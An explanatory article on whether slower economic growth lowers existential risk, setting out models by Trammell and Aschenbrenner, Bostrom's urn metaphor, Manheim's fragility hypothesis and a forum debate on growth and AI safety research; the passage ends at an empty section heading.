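# Economic growth and civilisational survival: does slower growth buy time to reach safety?

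## What is traded when growth is slowed for the sake of safety?

Economic growth is the rise in what a society can produce and consume. Over long periods it comes mainly from better technology, which also increases the harm people can do. Nuclear weapons were the first technology with which humanity might plausibly end itself, and engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence may be others. Since at least the 1970s, some writers have argued that societies should therefore grow more slowly, so that civilisation lasts longer and has time to make itself safe. Others reply that slow growth only prolongs the dangerous period. The dispute involves both economics and longtermism, the view in moral philosophy that people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

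*Existential Risk and Growth*, a talk by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) to a meeting of economists, presents the case for slowing growth before disputing it. The argument is that technological progress has so far raised the danger of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that humanity is now in a unique period of its history in which it will either become secure or perish. Faster progress could raise the danger further, so people who care about the long term should want slower progress.

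A society that slows its growth gives up prosperity to gain time. After a century, an economy that grows by 2% a year is about 7.2 times its present size, while one that grows by 1% is only 2.7 times. The extra time helps if people use it to reduce the danger, or if the danger comes from growth itself.

### The quantities involved

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner behind the talk, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a wider definition, which he told Andy Fitch also includes a collapse that leaves people as foragers for ever and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. The economic models mostly use the narrow definition and count only man-made catastrophes. Leaving out asteroids and supervolcanoes makes little difference, because the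 best estimate the paper cites puts the natural risk below one in 870,000 per year.

The technology level is a single index of what a society can do, and in the models it limits how much the society can consume. One level can include both dangers and protections, such as the skill to engineer a pathogen and the skill to detect a new disease and make a vaccine. Growth is a rise in this index. Acceleration and deceleration mean moving faster or slower through the same sequence of levels.

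The hazard rate is the probability per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Economists make different assumptions about what drives it. In one model from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, the hazard of extinction rises with consumption. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The probability of survival, or that no man-made existential catastrophe ever happens, is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

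Cumulative risk can be larger than 1, so it is not a probability. A cumulative risk of 0.1 leaves a 90% probability of survival, a cumulative risk of 1 leaves 37%, and a cumulative risk of 3 leaves 5%. If cumulative risk is infinite, the probability of survival is zero.

### A hazard that never changes

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and stays there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present-day hazard in their main simulation at about this value, to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. The value is assumed rather than measured, but it makes the arithmetic easy.

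The expected time until catastrophe is 1 divided by the hazard rate, or 1,000 years. The chance that civilisation lasts that long is e^(−1), or about 37%, because a few very long histories raise the average. Civilisation has an even chance of lasting 693 years, a 90% chance of lasting a century, and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord used the same kind of calculation to estimate natural extinction risk from how long humans have survived. Humans have been around for some 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the odds of surviving this long would be about one in 540 million, so the natural risk must be much lower than 1%. The same reasoning can't show that man-made risks are low, because the record since the first atomic bomb is less than a century long.

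### Lasting longer and lasting for good

People who want to slow growth for the sake of safety may want civilisation to last longer on average, or they may want it to have some chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. A policy can advance one of these aims without advancing the other. Cutting a constant hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% a year doubles the expected time before a catastrophe to 2,000 years, but the probability of never suffering one stays at zero.

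Survival in the strict sense requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough. The table shows the calculations for five paths.

| Path of the hazard rate | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% a year | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Constant at 0.05% a year | 61% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Starts at 0.1%; a half of that after 1,000 years, a third after 2,000, and so on | 50% | 9% | 0 |
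| Starts at 0.1%; a quarter of that after 1,000 years, a ninth after 2,000, and so on | 61% | 40% | 37% |
| Starts at 0.1%; halves every century | 87% | 87% | 87% |

On the third path, the hazard keeps falling towards zero, but a catastrophe is still certain to happen eventually. The expected time until it happens is nonetheless infinite. The hazard on this path shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, which is the borderline case. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, when the hazard falls as a power of time, cumulative risk is finite only if the hazard falls faster than 1/t.

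Longtermist writers often use a slightly looser standard than this. Ord calls the goal "existential security", where the risk "is low and stays low". Aird (2020), in *What is existential security*, takes this to include both a risk that trends downwards indefinitely and one that is extremely low and roughly stable. By the strict test, a downward trend may be too slow, and a stable risk always fails. How much this matters depends on how far ahead one looks. A constant hazard of one in a million per year gives humanity a 99.9% chance of lasting another 1,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting another million, which is about as long as Ord thinks humanity would have left if it lived as long as a typical species. Someone could call that safe enough. Aird's own definition, however, is that total risk across all time is low, which rules out a permanent constant hazard.

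Whether faster growth looks desirable can depend on whether the aim is to maximise civilisation's expected lifespan or its chance of surviving for good. A society that stayed at a primitive technology level for ever might face a tiny hazard and so expect to last an extremely long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that faster growth could shorten that expected lifespan, even though the primitive society has no chance of lasting for good. They also noted in their talk that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This does not fit the usual picture, in which longtermists recommend caution about growth and impatient people resist it.

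### State risk, transition risk and the time of perils

The effect of slower growth on these numbers depends on where the danger comes from. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition and lasts as long as that condition does. The standard example, given in the entry on the subject at the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), is an asteroid strike. If we have no way to deflect asteroids, a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029. A standing nuclear arsenal is dangerous in the same way. Suppose the hazard stays at 0.1% a year while the technology level doubles. At 2% growth, the doubling takes 35 years and adds 0.035 to cumulative risk. At 1% growth, it takes 70 years and adds twice as much.

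A transition risk, also called a step risk, comes from moving into a new condition, such as by developing or introducing a new technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the EA Forum entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. The total danger generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. Suppose each doubling of the technology level brings a 3% chance of catastrophe, however fast it happens. Ten doublings take about 700 years at 1% annual growth and 350 years at 2%, but the chance of surviving all ten is 74% in both cases. The slower society survives longer on average, but it is no more likely to survive permanently.

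A reader in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* proposed a thought experiment that illustrates the difference between state and transition risks. If growth halted for 1,000 years under a state risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe over that period would be 63%. The reader's intuition was that the hazard would instead drop to nearly nothing, because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. According to the EA Forum entry, Ord likewise infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because most of it is man-made and man-made risks tend to be transition risks. The inference is loose, since nuclear arsenals are man-made and remain dangerous long after their invention.

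The time of perils is the temporary period after a society becomes able to destroy itself and before it becomes safe. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). According to Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), Sagan thought the present era extraordinary because, for the first time, a species on Earth can destroy itself and can also secure its future by spreading to other planets. The philosopher Derek Parfit had described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how much would be lost if future generations never lived, and in 2011 he wrote that humanity was living "during the hinge of history". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) dates the start of the period to the atomic bomb. Ord told Fitch to picture a walk along a narrow ledge, a place to cross and leave behind.

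The dangerous period may not be temporary. The EA Forum's entry on the time of perils quotes Carl Shulman, who expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation from disease. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that writers mostly assert the hypothesis that the danger is temporary without much defence, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely agree with him about that. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on whether the hypothesis is true. In one model set out on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, if the risk stays at 20% in every century, reducing the risk in this century is worth at most five times the value of a single century.

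### From 1972 to 2023

Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace the idea that growth might destroy civilisation back at least to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. The report was about the environmental dangers of growth in the whole economy. People thought about extinction separately, and considered one danger at a time. Ord told Fitch that people began asking in 1945 whether nuclear weapons could cause extinction, lost interest when the Cold War ended, and returned to the question of extinction over climate change. He thinks John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) was the first serious attempt to consider the dangers together. Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002.

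In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see such calls as arguably reviving the sentiment of 1972. The resemblance is limited, because the signatories wanted to hold back one technology and did not object to economic growth in general. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones examined how a society should weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers, assuming that it must give up some of the benefits to reduce the dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner doubt that this assumption holds in the long run for technology as a whole. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero.

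### Slowing everything, slowing one technology, and stopping

If everything slows equally, civilisation reaches the same technology levels in the same order, but later. Both vaccines and the means of engineering a plague are delayed. Most of the formal models study this case because it is the simplest, though few governments could slow everything so evenly.

Slowing one technology changes the order in which technologies arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the danger from pandemics more than any change in the overall pace of research. This kind of policy is called differential technological development. Bostrom's doubts about fast progress in computer hardware also concern the timing of a particular technology. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, he judges the state risk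 of waiting without advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of building it, so in his view a delay adds little risk. Someone who thought the present state more dangerous could accept all his other premises and still want AI sooner.

A ten-year pause at a constant hazard of 0.1% a year adds 0.01 to cumulative risk, which lowers the probability of survival by about 1% of its value. The pause still raises the probability of survival overall if people use the ten years to cut later cumulative risk by more than 0.01. A six-month pause would need to cut it by only a twentieth as much.

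Stagnation means staying at one technology level permanently. Unless that level is perfectly safe, the hazard stays above zero forever and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that much of the economic literature assumes stagnation is perfectly safe. For that to be even close to true, a society that stopped growing today would have to get rid of its nuclear weapons and keep anyone from ever building them again.

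## Why might a slower path last longer?

Few people who want slower growth want a halt. They think a society that advances slowly will be better prepared for each new technology, because some safety work takes years however rich the society is. Others fear that researchers will eventually discover something lethal, or that technology will accumulate until civilisation collapses. Writers have used all of these concerns to argue for caution, but some support a slower pace better than others.

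### Research that money cannot hurry

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a world growing at 1% a year would do better than one growing at 4%. FAI stands for Friendly AI, a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity. He expected the future to depend on whether someone built such a system before someone else built an unfriendly one. Without that race, he would still have considered economic growth good.

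He thought slower growth would improve the chances of Friendly AI being built first, because a richer world has more researchers and computers, which speed up work on both kinds of AI, but unfriendly AI more. Building a Friendly AI requires a theory of how a system can improve itself without losing its original goals. Each insight in that theory depends on earlier ones, so doubling the number of researchers does not halve the time. An unfriendly AI needs less theory. Separate teams can work on its parts at the same time, and more computing power can make up for some of what the builders do not understand.

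Suppose the theory takes 30 one-year steps, however many people work on it, and an unfriendly AI takes 2,000 researcher-years to build. With 50 researchers, the unfriendly AI takes 40 years, so the theory is ready ten years before it. With 100, the unfriendly AI takes only 20 years, and the theory comes ten years too late.

Yudkowsky expected readers to object that growth also pays for safety research and produces more geniuses who might do it. He answered that the money and the geniuses would also go to general AI research, and would speed up unfriendly AI more than safety research. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should take or pass up chances to raise growth. He did not propose trying to slow the world economy, because the effect would probably be very small and many ways of trying would be risky.

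Wei Dai replied to the post with an argument that holds even if extra researchers help the safe and unsafe AI projects equally. Suppose an unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work to build and a safe one takes 2,000, and that people do 10 units of work a year on the unsafe AI and 1 on the safe one. In an economy that never grows, the unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If the economy and both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, the unsafe AI arrives after about 35 years.

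In either economy, safety researchers have done only about 100 of their 2,000 units by then. Growth doesn't put them further behind, but it leaves less time for something, such as a shift in public opinion, to change the balance. If the chance of such a change is 1% a year, it is 63% over a century and about 30% over 35 years. Growth would have to nearly triple the yearly chance to make up for the lost time. Dai accepted that growth might raise the yearly chance, but doubted that it would raise it enough.

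Yudkowsky suggested that the balance might change because the effective altruism movement and the community around his own writing were growing faster than the economy. Every extra year before the deadline would therefore leave them larger compared with the AI field. A commenter, owencb, thought this was perhaps the strongest single argument that growth was bad. He added that it depends on how much the movement's own growth speeds up when the economy's does, and that he did not know how to measure this.

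### The replies to Yudkowsky

The discussion under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ran to 175 comments. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the most sustained objections. He counted five claims that all had to be true:

- The value of the future depends mainly on whether people build a friendly or an unfriendly AI.
- This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
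- The result depends mainly on whether a theory of stable goals is ready.
- The main difficulty with this theory, compared with work on unfriendly AI, is that its steps have to come one after another.
- A 1% boost to the economy in one year noticeably changes how much of the AI work happens in parallel.

Christiano thought none of the five was more than 50% likely to be true, and he put the chance that all were true at under 1%. He guessed that even if they were all true, a boost of 1% for a year would make the future only 0.002% worse, so the expected loss was about 0.00002%. He thought the benefit from a lower risk of war was probably several orders of magnitude larger.

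Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even if it has already happened. He gave odds of at least 5 to 1 that the goals of a self-improving AI will decide the long-run future, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that friendly AI is harder to develop in parallel, and 10 to 1 or better that growth affects AI research at all. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives roughly 50% to 66%. No growth model could settle this wide disagreement, because it is about what AI is like and how people will build it.

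Christiano also argued in favour of growth. Growth would make no difference if it sped up everything equally, but it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, while ageing and natural disasters continue at their old pace. Wars and accidents speed up somewhat, but less than research does, so a faster-growing world has fewer wars before it reaches any given technology. This reverses Yudkowsky's argument, because some dangers, like some protections, depend on calendar time.

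Yudkowsky asked for a specific story in which these benefits outweighed the lost research time. He asked whether humanity would have been in a better position on AI if the century up to 2013 had taken ten fewer years. Christiano offered examples, such as a better-educated developer who rightly decides to delay running a system, but thought it a mistake to rely so heavily on detailed stories. Yudkowsky did not see why people would make better decisions with less time to think. He also trusted decision-makers' good sense less than Christiano did, and said history books were full of "jaw-dropping stupidity".

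Others questioned whether safety research is so hard to divide up. According to owencb, institutions such as peer review already let many people contribute to work whose steps depend on each other, and have helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. He also suspected that richer societies devote a larger share of their effort to work with no immediate benefit, which would include AI safety.

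A commenter called Kawoomba argued that research is such a small part of the world economy that the reason for a slowdown may matter more than the slowdown itself. For example, a cold war between the United States and China would reduce growth but speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed. The point considerably weakens his argument as a guide to action, because nobody can choose slower growth without choosing a particular cause of it.

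Yudkowsky and Dai both said the debate had made them less sure of a conclusion they had thought obvious, though neither gave it up. The participants argued from intuitions about how research works, and nobody produced data on how well either kind of AI work can be divided among more people.

### Institutions that lag behind technology

Safety also depends on laws, treaties and inspectors, which take time to set up. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), explains why international agreements can take decades. Governments have to understand why they need an agreement, answer objections, negotiate terms and build the institutions to carry them out. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Despite wide agreement during the Cold War that nuclear weapons could annihilate the northern hemisphere, decades of effort produced only limited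 disarmament.

Suppose a treaty takes 30 years to negotiate, however fast the economy grows. At 2% annual growth, the technology level rises by 81% during the talks. At 1% growth it rises by 35%, so when the talks end, the world is much more like the one the diplomats set out to regulate. Bostrom worries that the time between a danger becoming obvious and the last chance to prevent it could be very short. The last chance could even pass before the danger becomes obvious, if people can plausibly deny the danger or if explaining it would teach someone how to cause it.

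Slower growth helps here only if institutions improve at a pace that does not depend on growth. This seems more plausible for treaties than for policing. Bostrom sees governments quickly becoming more able to monitor their citizens, which he attributes to better surveillance technology. He calculates that if constant monitoring cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. Slower progress in electronics would delay such monitoring. He sees no equally strong trend towards effective global governance. But the nuclear example shows that governments can fail to use the time even when they have decades.

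### A model in which slower is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly favour faster growth, but they give a mathematical example in which safety measures improve only with time and accelerating technology is fatal. The hazard rate is the technology level multiplied by x, a factor representing the effect of policies and tools that make the world safer as time passes. Speeding up technology does not affect x. It equals (1+t)^(−2), where t is the time elapsed, so it falls to a quarter of its starting value after one unit of time and to a ninth after two.

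The technology level is (1+t)^k, where k is the speed of technology. At k = 0 technology stands still, and at k = 1 it rises in a straight line. To get actual probabilities, the hazard also needs a starting value. Here it is 0.1 per unit of time, which is an addition for illustration and does not appear in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version. The hazard rate is then

0.1 × (1+t)^(k−2).

Cumulative risk is 0.1/(1−k) if k is below 1 and infinite if k is 1 or more. The table also shows the chance of lasting 1,000 years, assuming one unit of time is a century, so the starting hazard is about 0.1% a year.

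| Speed of technology (k) | Cumulative risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 91% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 87% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 83% | 61% |
| 1 | infinite | 79% | 0 |
| 1.5 | infinite | 63% | 0 |

Raising k from 0.8 to 1 lowers the chance of lasting a millennium only from 83% to 79%, but it lowers the chance of lasting for good from 61% to zero. The hazard keeps falling on both paths, so people living through those first thousand years would have little reason to suspect that the faster path was doomed.

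Freezing technology altogether gives the best result, because x keeps falling without new technology. Whether x can keep falling depends partly on what counts as technology. Bostrom uses the word broadly enough to include scientific ideas and institutional design. Under that definition, a society without any new technology could not keep inventing better safeguards, and x would eventually stop falling.

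The result also changes if technology improves protection as well as adding danger. Suppose each 1% rise in the technology level raises the danger by 1% but lowers x by 0.5%. The probability of survival at k = 1 is then 82% instead of zero. If each 1% rise lowered x by 1%, the two effects would cancel out and the speed of technology would not matter. If it lowered x by more than 1%, faster technology would be safer. So the example supports slowing down only if technology adds more danger than protection and the remaining protection arrives at a pace that does not depend on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner present the example as a limit on their argument for acceleration, which assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. They expect the conclusion to reverse if policymakers adjust x as technology advances.

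### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom's 2019 paper is mainly about the possibility that some invention is ruinous whatever people intended by it. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he puts down to luck.

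Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's version, a battery, a piece of metal and some glass would have been enough, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. A ban on nuclear physics might have delayed the discovery, but somebody would eventually have leaked or rediscovered it.

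The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

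Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is far less than an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity were very likely to survive. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He divides the dangers into four types:

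- **Type 1: destruction becomes too easy.** Bostrom's "easy nukes" belong here. So does a pathogen that kills billions and that five semi-skilled people could make in a year, which he thinks would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.
- **Type 2a: powerful actors gain a reason to cause destruction.** If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, each superpower might have hoped to escape retaliation by striking first.
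- **Type 2b: many people each do a little harm.** Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the world was heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of 3.
- **Type 0: an accident that nobody foresaw.** In 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for a bomb test called Castle Bravo. They got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

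As with other transition risks, drawing more slowly from the urn delays a black ball but does not prevent it. (In more formal treatments of the urn, the pace can also affect how dangerous each draw is.) The delay therefore helps only if the world uses it to get better at handling black balls. Bostrom writes that it can be useful "to buy a little time".

He gives an example of how much a delay could be worth and why people might not wait. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight, and concluded that it would not. If they had found a 1% chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to be sure, the leaders of the bomb project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany might not wait. A slowdown that affected every country equally would ease this problem, whereas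 one country slowing down alone could make it worse.

Even so, Bostrom calls a general renunciation of technology "exceedingly unpromising". People almost everywhere would have to stop inventing, which is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would be so great a loss that he counts it as an existential catastrophe. He does favour restricting particular lines of research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make weapons material easier to produce and would at best make nuclear energy slightly cheaper. But such restrictions are not a general solution, because destruction may remain easier than defence even at the highest level of technology. For a general solution he looks to intensive preventive policing and strong global governance, although he acknowledges that a tyranny could use both.

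One participant in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objected that Bostrom's metaphor of drawing inventions from an urn makes disaster seem inevitable, which Bostrom does not claim. The urn may contain no black balls, the inventions that would destroy civilisation by default. Some inventions may end a period of danger, as a cheap defence against nuclear explosions would. If such a defence can be developed, a slower society remains exposed for longer.

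### Too many white balls

According to David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), a civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that useful technologies come to depend on one another until a single failure can bring down many of them. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

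In the simplest mathematical model, a system fails if any of its parts fails. If each part independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a system with ten parts has about a 10% chance of failing that year. With a hundred equally reliable parts, the chance is 63%.

Manheim compares farms past and present. An efficient farm once needed a family to manage it, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours if it lost one of these. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software on distant servers. Other farms rely on the same things, so they may all lose them at once. Engineers call such systems tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one place spreads quickly. When the 2011 tsunami shut a single factory in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their metallic paint suppliers had been buying pigment from it.

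Manheim says the hypothesis that fragility will keep growing depends on three assumptions and fails if any of them is false. The first is that, in at least one critical area such as agriculture or communications, new technology keeps favouring efficiency over resilience. The second is that growth does not make resources so abundant that robust systems are cheap. The third is that weaknesses remain hard to find. Computer networks are a partial counterexample because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail, though Manheim notes that such designs protect mainly against the failures people expect.

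Market forces may not correct the problem. A company can lose no more than its own existence, even if its failure causes others to fail, so it spends less on reliability than would be best for everyone. The money it does spend can make the eventual failure larger, because when failures are rarer, people build further on systems that seem to work.

If fragility depends only on how complex the world has become, slower growth only delays the collapse and keeps civilisation at each dangerous level for longer. But Manheim also argues that collapse happens only if failures are rare enough that people build far more than they can maintain or replace before something breaks. How much they build in that time depends on the speed of growth. Suppose a hidden flaw takes 20 years to cause a failure. A society that adds a new layer of dependent systems every five years will have built four layers on top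 of the flaw by then, and will probably have discarded the older equipment and lost the workers who knew how to use it. A society growing at half that pace will have built two layers, and has a better chance of being able to return to the older systems.

Manheim thinks that restrictions on technological development and effective global governance could each plausibly reduce the risk a great deal. But he specifically recommends putting more money into technologies that promote resilience and considering what would happen if each new technology failed. A society could do both without growing more slowly. It is also unclear how often the collapse he describes would be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might rebuild.

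### A longer life without a chance of permanent survival

Slower growth can make civilisation last longer even where permanent survival is impossible. Bostrom remarks that even if devastation were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to come later, when they and the people they love might no longer be alive.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, growth could shorten civilisation's expected lifespan. A planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, and the outcome depends on gamma (γ), which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When gamma is below 1, the benefit shrinks so slowly that the planner always accepts some danger in exchange for more consumption. The planner spends more and more on safety, but only enough to hold the hazard rate roughly constant, so a catastrophe eventually happens.

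Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, at a hazard of 0.024% a year. Under their formulas, a society that stayed at that technology level for ever would last about 4,200 years on average. If it instead grew by 2% a year, with gamma at 0.5 and the simulation's other values unchanged, its hazard would eventually settle at 0.5% a year, and from then on it would last another 200 years on average. A more patient planner, with a discount rate of 1% instead of 2%, would accept a hazard of 0.17%, which raises that average to about 600 years.

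Slowing growth has a different effect from stopping it. If growth in this example were 1% instead of 2%, the hazard would settle slightly higher, at 0.58% a year, because a planner who expects less growth has less reason to protect the future. The slower society benefits only because it takes longer to reach that level.

The result also depends on gamma being below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their simulation, a central estimate from macroeconomic research. At that value, the hazard eventually falls fast enough to give civilisation a chance of surviving permanently.

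## Why might a faster path be the safer one?

A society already in danger may do best to get through it quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from this idea. In their first model, nobody chooses how much to spend on safety, and inventing something carries no danger of its own. The hazard rate depends only on the technology level, which keeps rising without limit. The rate can rise or fall from one level to the next, but it never reaches zero. They credit Bostrom with making the central point informally in 2014.

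Suppose the next stretch of technological development carries a 0.2% annual risk of ending civilisation, and the risk after it is negligible. At the present pace the stretch takes 100 years, and civilisation has an 82% chance of surviving it. At double speed it takes 50 years and the chance is 90%. At half speed it takes 200 years and the chance is 67%. If society stops partway and stays there, the annual risk continues indefinitely. Its chance of survival is then 14% after 1,000 years and about one in 22,000 after 5,000, and keeps falling towards zero.

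### Adding up risk by level instead of by year

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a change of variables to add up the risk by technology level rather than year by year.

Let A be the technology level, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and s(A) the speed at which society moves through it, in units of technology per year. A small step up, of size dA, takes dA/s(A) years. The risk that society runs during the step is the hazard rate multiplied by the time, or δ(A) × dA/s(A). Adding up all the steps from today's level onwards gives cumulative risk:

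X = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA

This gives the same total as adding up the risk year by year, as long as society passes through each level exactly once. A collapse that returned it to an earlier level would make it face some of the risks twice.

Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any level lowers the risk at that level without changing the risk at any other. A society that moved twice as fast throughout would halve its cumulative risk. This holds whether the hazard is rising or falling.

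Aschenbrenner had made a similar claim in an earlier essay, a passage of which appears in *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that faster growth shrinks the area under the risk curve, mainly because people who get rich sooner also start paying for safety sooner. In the later model, part of this effect remains even if they never pay for safety.

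### Why the faster path can look worse

Suppose society has four more technology levels to pass through before it is safe, with hazards of 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.1% a year. It spends 50 years at each level at the present pace, or 25 at double speed.

| Years from now | Chance of a catastrophe by then, at the present pace | Chance of a catastrophe by then, at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 6% |
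| 100 | 12% | 17% |
| 150 | 28% | 17% |
| 200 or more | 31% | 17% |

For about the first 115 years, the faster society is more likely to have destroyed itself, because it reaches the dangerous levels sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people living through such an acceleration could easily conclude that it was lowering their chance of long-term survival, though in this model it does not.

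They would still be right to worry about their own lifetimes. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader, riceissa, noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the next hundred years in graphs from an early draft by Aschenbrenner. Another reader, Alex HT, agreed that this could matter a great deal. If advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years and settles humanity's fate, the later benefits of faster growth never come.

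A short boom is also a less reliable way to reduce risk than a lasting gain. In a talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner called the effect ambiguous when faster progress now means slower progress later. Suppose a boom gets the society in the table through its first level in 25 years instead of 50, but a slump then keeps it at the third level for an extra 25 years. The boom takes 0.0125 off cumulative risk and the slump adds 0.1, so the society faces more risk overall than it would have at a steady pace.

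### A dilemma about the far future

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that there are only two possibilities. If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually. Skipping a dangerous decade removes only a finite amount of that risk, so a catastrophe remains certain. If advanced technology does become safe enough, cumulative risk is finite and skipping the decade raises the chance of survival. In the example of the 100-year stretch, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises it from 81.9% to 83.5%.

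Someone who cares only about permanent survival can therefore favour a temporary acceleration without knowing which possibility is true, because it raises the chance of permanent survival in one case and leaves it at zero in the other.

A permanent change of pace can do more, because it can determine whether cumulative risk is finite or infinite. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year during the present doubling of the technology level and falls by a tenth with each later doubling. At 2% annual growth, a doubling takes 35 years and the probability of survival is 70%. At 1% growth, a doubling takes 70 years and the probability is 50%. Now suppose technology instead improves by the same amount every year, so that the first doubling takes 35 years, the second 70 and the third 140. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, while the hazard falls by only a tenth, so each adds 1.8 times as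 much risk as the last. Cumulative risk becomes infinite, even though technology keeps improving and the hazard keeps falling.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that the model gives no reason to believe later technology will be safer. If progress has raised the hazard so far, they write, someone who speeds it up to reduce existential risk is acting on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They look for a better reason in how richer societies spend on safety.

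Speed still affects how long a doomed civilisation lasts. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for the next century and then 1% a year for ever. Civilisation lasts 186 years on average at the present pace, 144 years if it reaches the 1% stage twice as fast, and 263 years if it gets there half as fast.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord makes a related point about the quality of life. He imagines science, the economy, laws and moral norms all reaching each future stage a year early. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the end, when life may be much better. But if progress itself leads to the end, perhaps through an invention that soon kills everyone, the end also comes a year early, and people lose a year at today's quality of life without gaining one later.

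He doesn't judge which kind of ending is more likely. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, his fatal invention would be a technology level at which the hazard becomes overwhelming. Slowing down wouldn't save civilisation from it, but it would give people more years before it arrived.

Benjamin Todd raised a similar concern in the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft. He suggested that the expected number of lives may be what matters, rather than the chance of lasting for ever, because a doomed civilisation might still have tens of millions of years ahead of it. Aschenbrenner replied that futures in which humanity survives for a very long time are far more valuable than any in which catastrophe is inevitable, but said he wanted to think more about doomed civilisations that last a fairly long time.

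### What happens to a society that stops

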